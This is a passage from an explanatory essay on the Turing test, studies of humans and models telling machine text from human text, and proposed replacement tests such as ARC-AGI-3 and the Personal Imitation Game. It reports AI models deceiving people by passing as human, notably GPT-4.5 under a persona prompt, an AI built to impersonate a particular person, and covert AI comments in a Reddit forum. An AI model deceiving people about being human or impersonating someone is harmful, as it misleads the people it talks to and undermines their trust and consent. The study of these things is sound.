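The persona prompt provides more direct evidence. It doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model's knowledge or ability to reason. If the win rate measured intelligence, GPT-4.5 should have scored about the same with and without the prompt.

Researchers can also run the same kind of test on abilities that hardly anyone would call thinking. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 37 AI systems in 72,191 tests across six tasks, including conversation and colour estimation. A machine that perfectly imitates a person's estimate of a colour has achieved little beyond humanlikeness in that task.

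### Differences that people miss

A pass means that interrogators didn't find a usable difference between the machine and the person, though one may still exist. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between a difference that interrogators missed and no difference at all by giving people and language models the same judging task.

In the study, people and GPT models read short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, and answered a written question about what a character in each story meant or thought. The study used only correct answers, so that no judge could spot the machine by its mistakes. Each judge saw one human answer and one machine answer to the same question and had to say which was which. Of the 3,824 human judges, who each made a single judgment, 1,904 judged answers by GPT-4 and 1,920 judged answers by GPT-5.

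Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy using d′, which is zero for a judge who guesses and rises as the judge gets better at telling the machine's answers from the human's. People scored between 1.1 and 1.4 against GPT-4, but only 0.8 against GPT-5 when they had to pick the machine's answer and 0.3 when they had to pick the human's. GPT-5, judging the same pairs, scored about 2.0 on both tasks. This means people were right roughly 55% to 65% of the time against GPT-5, while GPT-5 was right roughly 84% of the time or more.

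A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5's answers had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Human judges made little use of these differences and still relied on length, which had helped identify GPT-4 but no longer distinguished GPT-5 from people. The judges may have learned to recognise an older generation of chatbots.

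These were single written answers, though, and nobody had told GPT-5 to imitate a person. People also did better than chance, so GPT-5 didn't pass. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Turing's game because it used 557 pairs of conversations from the UCSD experiment. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, picked out the human in 89% of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, and the original interrogators in 55%. When the machine had a persona prompt, Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and people's from 69% to 40%, while GPTZero's held steady. So even the conversations in which GPT-4.5 beat real people contained signs of a machine that most interrogators missed or misread. However, the best judges were newer than the models they judged, and may have had an advantage from seeing those models' text in training.

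*When machines judge humanness*, published in October 2026, seems to contradict all this. Seven chatbots asked hidden witnesses up to ten questions each and then judged whether the witnesses were human. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that they identified only three AI witnesses in 98 tests. On average, they rated machines 88% likely to be human and actual people 78%. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) reports that the people were 20 members of the research group. The chatbots caught 6.1% of the machines given minimal instructions for passing as human and none of those given detailed ones.

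The designs differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. These chatbots were older, among them ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they judged one witness at a time, so they could call nearly everyone human. GPT-5 always had a human answer to compare with the machine's. The machine witnesses were also trying to pass as human, and Hager and colleagues found that a persona prompt makes even newer chatbots less accurate. However, a readiness to answer "human" doesn't explain why the chatbots rated machines above people. They seem to have been wrong about what people sound like. GPT-4 had a similar problem in Zhao and colleagues' study, where it was asked to pick the human answer and chose the machine's more than half the time.

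Together these studies weaken the inference that if people couldn't tell a machine from a human, there was no difference to find. They don't show that GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 lacks intelligence, since heavy punctuation isn't evidence of a failure to think. Skill at spotting machines also doesn't show that a judge understands minds. GPTZero relies on statistical patterns in text, and Hager and colleagues acknowledge that its success casts doubt on the idea that judging well requires understanding how others think.

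### The case for taking a pass seriously

Some researchers count the UCSD result as evidence of intelligence. In February 2026 Nature published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UCSD, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They answer that it does, citing GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test along with what models have done in fields such as mathematics. Their argument doesn't depend on the test being sufficient by itself, so Block's imaginary machine doesn't refute it. General intelligence also requires breadth, and a model that can both prove theorems and chat convincingly has more breadth than one that can only prove theorems. But the effect of the persona prompt suggests that passing the test adds only a little to their case, and that the mathematics is much stronger evidence.

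Rapaport defends Turing without claiming that the models are intelligent. He argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a machine to be intelligent, and he quotes Turing's 1948 remark that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Rapaport compares the interrogator to a judge in a cooking contest, whose verdict depends partly on taste. The interrogator can ignore how the machine produces its answers, just as we judge people by what they say and do without examining their neurons. This answers Block and Searle directly, but by changing the question they asked.

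The verdict then depends heavily on who is judging. Rapaport distinguishes "credulous" judges, who have a friendly conversation and treat the model as intelligent, from "incredulous" ones, who probe it for particular abilities. He lists 18 of these abilities, including making plans, remembering what it has been told and caring about truth, and concludes that current models would fail an incredulous judge. Part of the list is out of date, since models now plan and carry out long software tasks, and Rapaport warns that they may already do some of the things he says they can't. It also isn't clear why the incredulous judge's list should count for more than the credulous judge's impression if intelligence depends on the judge. Rapaport's practical reason is that people who think fluent models are intelligent also tend to trust them, and the models aren't reliable enough for that.

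Jones and Bergen value the test for reasons that don't depend on what intelligence is. Most AI benchmarks consist of fixed questions, which can leak into a model's training data. An interrogator can invent a question on the spot, follow up a vague answer or change the subject, so the test shows how a model performs against a person who is trying to expose it. It also measures deception. Jones described it to UC San Diego as "a game about lying for the models" and said the models seem to be very good at it. His interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, and they had a real person to compare it with. Someone who gets a message from a stranger online usually has neither advantage, so the win rates at UCSD may well understate how easily a model could pass as a person outside the laboratory.

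## What has been proposed in its place?

A machine can pass Turing's test by seeming human, whatever its other abilities, and most of the proposed replacements try to fix that weakness. Some require more thorough imitation, while others drop imitation and set puzzles or real work. Machines have already passed several of these tests, as they did Turing's, and experts again doubted that passing meant much.

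### Harder imitation

The most demanding proposal is the Total Turing Test, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1991. It requires a robot to do everything people generally can, in the physical world as well as in conversation. Harnad was partly answering Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man shuffles symbols that mean nothing to him. A robot that has to fetch a cup, by contrast, needs some connection between the word "cup" and actual cups.

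No robot is close to passing. In *Intelligence is not deception*, the philosopher Markus Pantsar (2025) objects that the test is needlessly limiting, because only a machine that can move around could pass. A program without a body would fail however well it reasoned, so its failure would tell us little about its intelligence. A pass would be much better evidence than five minutes of chat, because a persona prompt can't teach a robot physical tasks such as cooking dinner. Block's objection still applies in principle, though, because the test measures only behaviour.

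The Personal Imitation Game, described in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), keeps the machine hidden but has it imitate a particular person to people who know that person. An interrogator types in a shared chat room with two players, the target and someone impersonating the target. The three have up to ten minutes to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. When ten groups of three people who knew each other well played without a machine, interrogators picked the real target in 17 of 30 games, which is not significantly better than guessing.

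The researchers then built a machine to impersonate the paper's lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, his personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system also retrieved 50 relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages that he and his contacts had exchanged over a decade. Twenty of his friends played, unaware that a machine was taking part. When the machine competed against one of these friends, both pretending to be him, interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 10 games. The machine won 7 of 20 games against the author himself.

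Neither result differs significantly from chance. With so few games, the machine would have had to win at least nine of the ten, or lose at least fifteen of the twenty, to reach significance. A bigger problem with the first study is that if people can't reliably tell a friend from another friend's imitation, a machine doesn't have to be very good to fool them. They struggled partly because Wellyanto and colleagues set topics to prevent revealing questions, such as what the interrogator had given the target for his birthday. A suspicious friend would ask exactly that kind of question.

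Some friends noticed the machine overdoing the author's habits. It used too many emojis and typed his "let's gooooo" too early, and it didn't push back when one of them called it incompetent. These mistakes made it less like the author, and the game measures only that likeness. A perfect imitation of a dull man would pass, so the game has the same fault as Turing's as a test of intelligence. It is more useful for measuring how easily someone could build a machine to impersonate you. On that point the result is worrying, because only 6 of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI.

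### Puzzles with right answers

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test without the Turing test's deception or judges. In 2011 he proposed the Winograd schema challenge, named after the AI researcher Terry Winograd. Each question asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. People find these questions trivial. Levesque expected that a machine would need some knowledge of how objects fit inside each other, because the two versions contain almost the same words.

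In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% of such questions right. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar questions were scoring about 90%. A group that included two of Levesque's original collaborators later declared the challenge defeated, but did not conclude that machines had acquired common sense. The challenge avoided the problem of gullible judges, but its designers found that a machine could pass it without the common sense it was meant to test.

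François Chollet, a software engineer at Google when he devised the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), thought that most tests reward memory. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so every ARC puzzle has a rule that the solver shouldn't have met before. The solver sees a few examples made of coloured shapes, works out the rule and applies it to a new case. *Beyond Turing*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a puzzle from a variant by Melanie Mitchell's group in which the rule is that the colours swap places. A yellow square above a blue one becomes a blue square above a yellow one, and a red circle above a green one becomes a green circle above a red one.

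Chollet told the magazine in 2024 that the best AI systems solved about 30% of ARC puzzles, while people solved 80%. He said that language models were "100% about memorization" and could not adapt. Two years later, ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs the benchmark, listed several models at 98.5% on the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games with no instructions, stated rules or stated goal. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to move around to discover what the guards do and what counts as winning, and then use that knowledge on harder levels. The foundation kept language and outside knowledge out of the games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), so a model can't rely on what it has read. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the games came out on 25 March 2026, people could solve all of them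 and the best AI systems scored 0.26%.

That gap lasted little more than five months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% at the start of September, and ARC Prize's table lists its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100% in November. Both figures come from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the standard setup, GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

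ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two setups differ in what the model can remember. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapted setup raised the best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $19,000. OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in July in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, pointing out that commercial developers fit the surrounding software to each model.

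The adapted setup, which lets GPT-6.2 remember its reasoning between moves, raised its score from 70.3% to 100% without any change to the model. The persona prompt also doubled GPT-4.5's win rate at UCSD without changing the model, but it helped GPT-4.5 disguise itself as a person. A person who kept forgetting their reasoning between moves would also play badly, so the 100% is probably the better guide to what GPT-6.2 can do. The 70.3% is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

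These results are impressive by Chollet's definition of intelligence. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many moves they needed. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, so it was learning the games efficiently and not just trying everything. Yet ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Some of the older puzzles may also need less general ability than one might think. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, about one five-thousandth the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B, scored 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the second version.

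ARC avoids the main faults of Turing's test, since the machine doesn't have to deceive anyone and the answers don't depend on a judge's taste. But each version is built around what current machines can't do, so it loses its purpose once they can do it. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will have tasks that require new ideas. The series works well for tracking progress, but it doesn't give us a criterion that would settle whether a machine is intelligent, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that it does.

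The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and the computer scientist Marco Ragni proposed in 2023 to examine how a model reaches its answers. They would ask it, for example, whether it follows from "Ann is intelligent" that she is intelligent or rich, or both. Logically it does, but most people reject the inference because nothing suggests that Ann is rich. If the model also rejected it, the researchers would ask it to explain why, and then search its source code for components that work as human reasoning does.

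This proposal answers Block's objection better than the others because it takes account of how a machine produces its answers. But it suits language models poorly, because their behaviour comes from billions of trained numbers and no line of code interprets "or". The first step also penalises a machine for being more logical than people, so it again rewards humanlikeness. Huma Shah, a computing professor at Coventry University who has run Turing tests, told Communications of the ACM that an interrogator in Turing's game could already ask such questions.

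### Making money

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing what a machine can do instead of what it can say, by giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to turn the money into $1 million. *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Shin, 2023) reports that the AI would have to invent a product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and sell the product online. Suleyman thought that a machine would manage this within two years. Those two years ended in June 2025 without a known success, and nobody appears to have run the test at full scale.

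In a much smaller experiment in 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and took customer requests, but it also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let people talk it into discounts, and lost money. Newer models did better in a later round. In December 2026, Paktechstan, the news site that published Faisal's article, reported that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and that all of them lost money. Many sound businesses lose money in their first three days, so this is weak evidence about what the agents could do in a year.

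A machine can't pass Suleyman's test by posing as a bored student in a chat, and the result doesn't depend on an impressionable judge. But Pantsar asks how many people could pass it. Nearly everyone we regard as intelligent would fail, so a machine's failure means little. A success might mean little too, because one lucky product can make a fortune. Luck would matter less if many copies of the same AI each started a business, but 20 copies would need $2 million in starting capital. The test also doesn't stop the machine from making its million by cheating customers, which would be a worse deception than pretending to be human in a conversation.

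The philosopher Nicola Damassino's Questioning Turing Test, which Pantsar also discusses, is easier to run. The machine asks questions, as a doctor or detective would, and the test assesses both its strategy and whether it finds the answer. An inquiry has a right answer, and the experimenters can repeat it as often as they like and compare the machine with people.

### Judgement over months

Other proposals keep the human judges but give them more time or more expertise. The computer scientist Vinay Chaudhri has proposed that experts question a machine about their own subject in long sessions. This answers much of Hayes and Ford's complaint about judges, since a chemist will notice a bad answer about chemistry that a student would miss. The sessions resemble those in the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, but the experts would judge the machine's knowledge, so it wouldn't gain by pretending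 to be ignorant. The main drawbacks are that experts' time is expensive and that the result is narrow, because a machine that satisfies chemists may know nothing about law.

Mark Kennedy and Nelson Phillips, who study organisations, proposed the "participation game" in 2023. A machine joins people in a creative contest in which the players apply, bend and stretch the categories they use to make sense of the world, for example by arguing about whether a new kind of object counts as art. Taking part is a better goal than passing as someone else, but there is no obvious way to score the game. If the players decide which contributions are worth taking up, the result depends on their taste, much as it does in Turing's game.

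Pantsar's own proposal is the most detailed of these. He objects that Turing's test treats the ability to deceive as a sign of intelligence, although many birds deceive predators by pretending to be injured, apparently by instinct. In his community-based intelligence test, an AI joins an existing online community as a new human member would, and nobody tells the other members that it is an AI. It then takes part in whatever the community does. Among mathematicians, it might write and discuss papers for a couple of years. If it joined along with some human newcomers, the members later learn that one of the newcomers was a machine and have to say which. If they can't, the AI passes.

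Pantsar admits that hiding the machine's identity is also deception, but he distinguishes it from training a machine to give deceptive answers. His AI would be trained to do good mathematics and would tell the truth if someone asked whether it was a computer. It would already have failed by then, because the question shows that someone had become suspicious. This is a weakness in the proposal, because a machine that still has to go unnoticed to pass would fail if it proved theorems faster than any person could.

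Pantsar had no plans to run the test when he published it. The group chats in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* each lasted three minutes, and everyone knew that they had to find the humans, so the chats were not a trial of his test. Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer, without meaning to test intelligence, when they secretly posted AI-written comments for months in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Many members were furious when the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Pantsar's rules would discourage the invented personal histories that some of the accounts used, but his test would also involve experimenting on people without their consent.

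Events have also weakened the case for secrecy in his main example. Pantsar hides the machine so that prejudice won't affect the verdict. Yet Levent Alpöge worked openly with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and a computer could check every step. A community with a good way to check work doesn't need to be fooled about who did it. Secrecy may still be useful in fields where quality is a matter of opinion, such as poetry.

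### The case against a single successor

Speakers at the Royal Society meeting in October 2025 questioned whether the Turing test needs a successor. They wanted researchers to test AI systems for safety and for particular abilities useful to people. A hospital choosing a program to read X-rays needs to know how often the program misses a tumour, which a score for general intelligence wouldn't show. Researchers can also find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice without defining intelligence. Shah's remark that researchers can't agree on the "I" in "AI" supports this view, because anyone designing a single test of intelligence has to assume a definition of it.

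A single public test still has advantages. Few people outside the field can follow dozens of specialised tests, and companies can choose to advertise the ones on which they do well. In the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's best model has a perfect score on the setup that suits it, and only the common setup shows that Anthropic's model is ahead under the same conditions. A target fixed in advance also makes predictions easier to check. Suleyman's forecast for his test was clear enough to be proved wrong, unlike most predictions about machine intelligence.

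But these are arguments for common rules and independent testers, and a set of specialised tests can have both. A single famous test may also quickly stop being informative because so many people are trying to beat it. This year's ARC competitions drew 8,466 teams, according to Faisal. The speakers at the Royal Society have the better case when the purpose is to decide what to build, buy or restrict.

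Their approach doesn't exclude imitation games, though. Whether a machine can pass as a person, or as a particular person, is itself a safety question. Wellyanto and colleagues built their impersonator from a commercial model, without special hardware or extra training. They gave it a message archive, which millions of people could also assemble, along with the target's personality test and his description of himself. Someone building an impersonator without the target's consent would have to guess at the last two.
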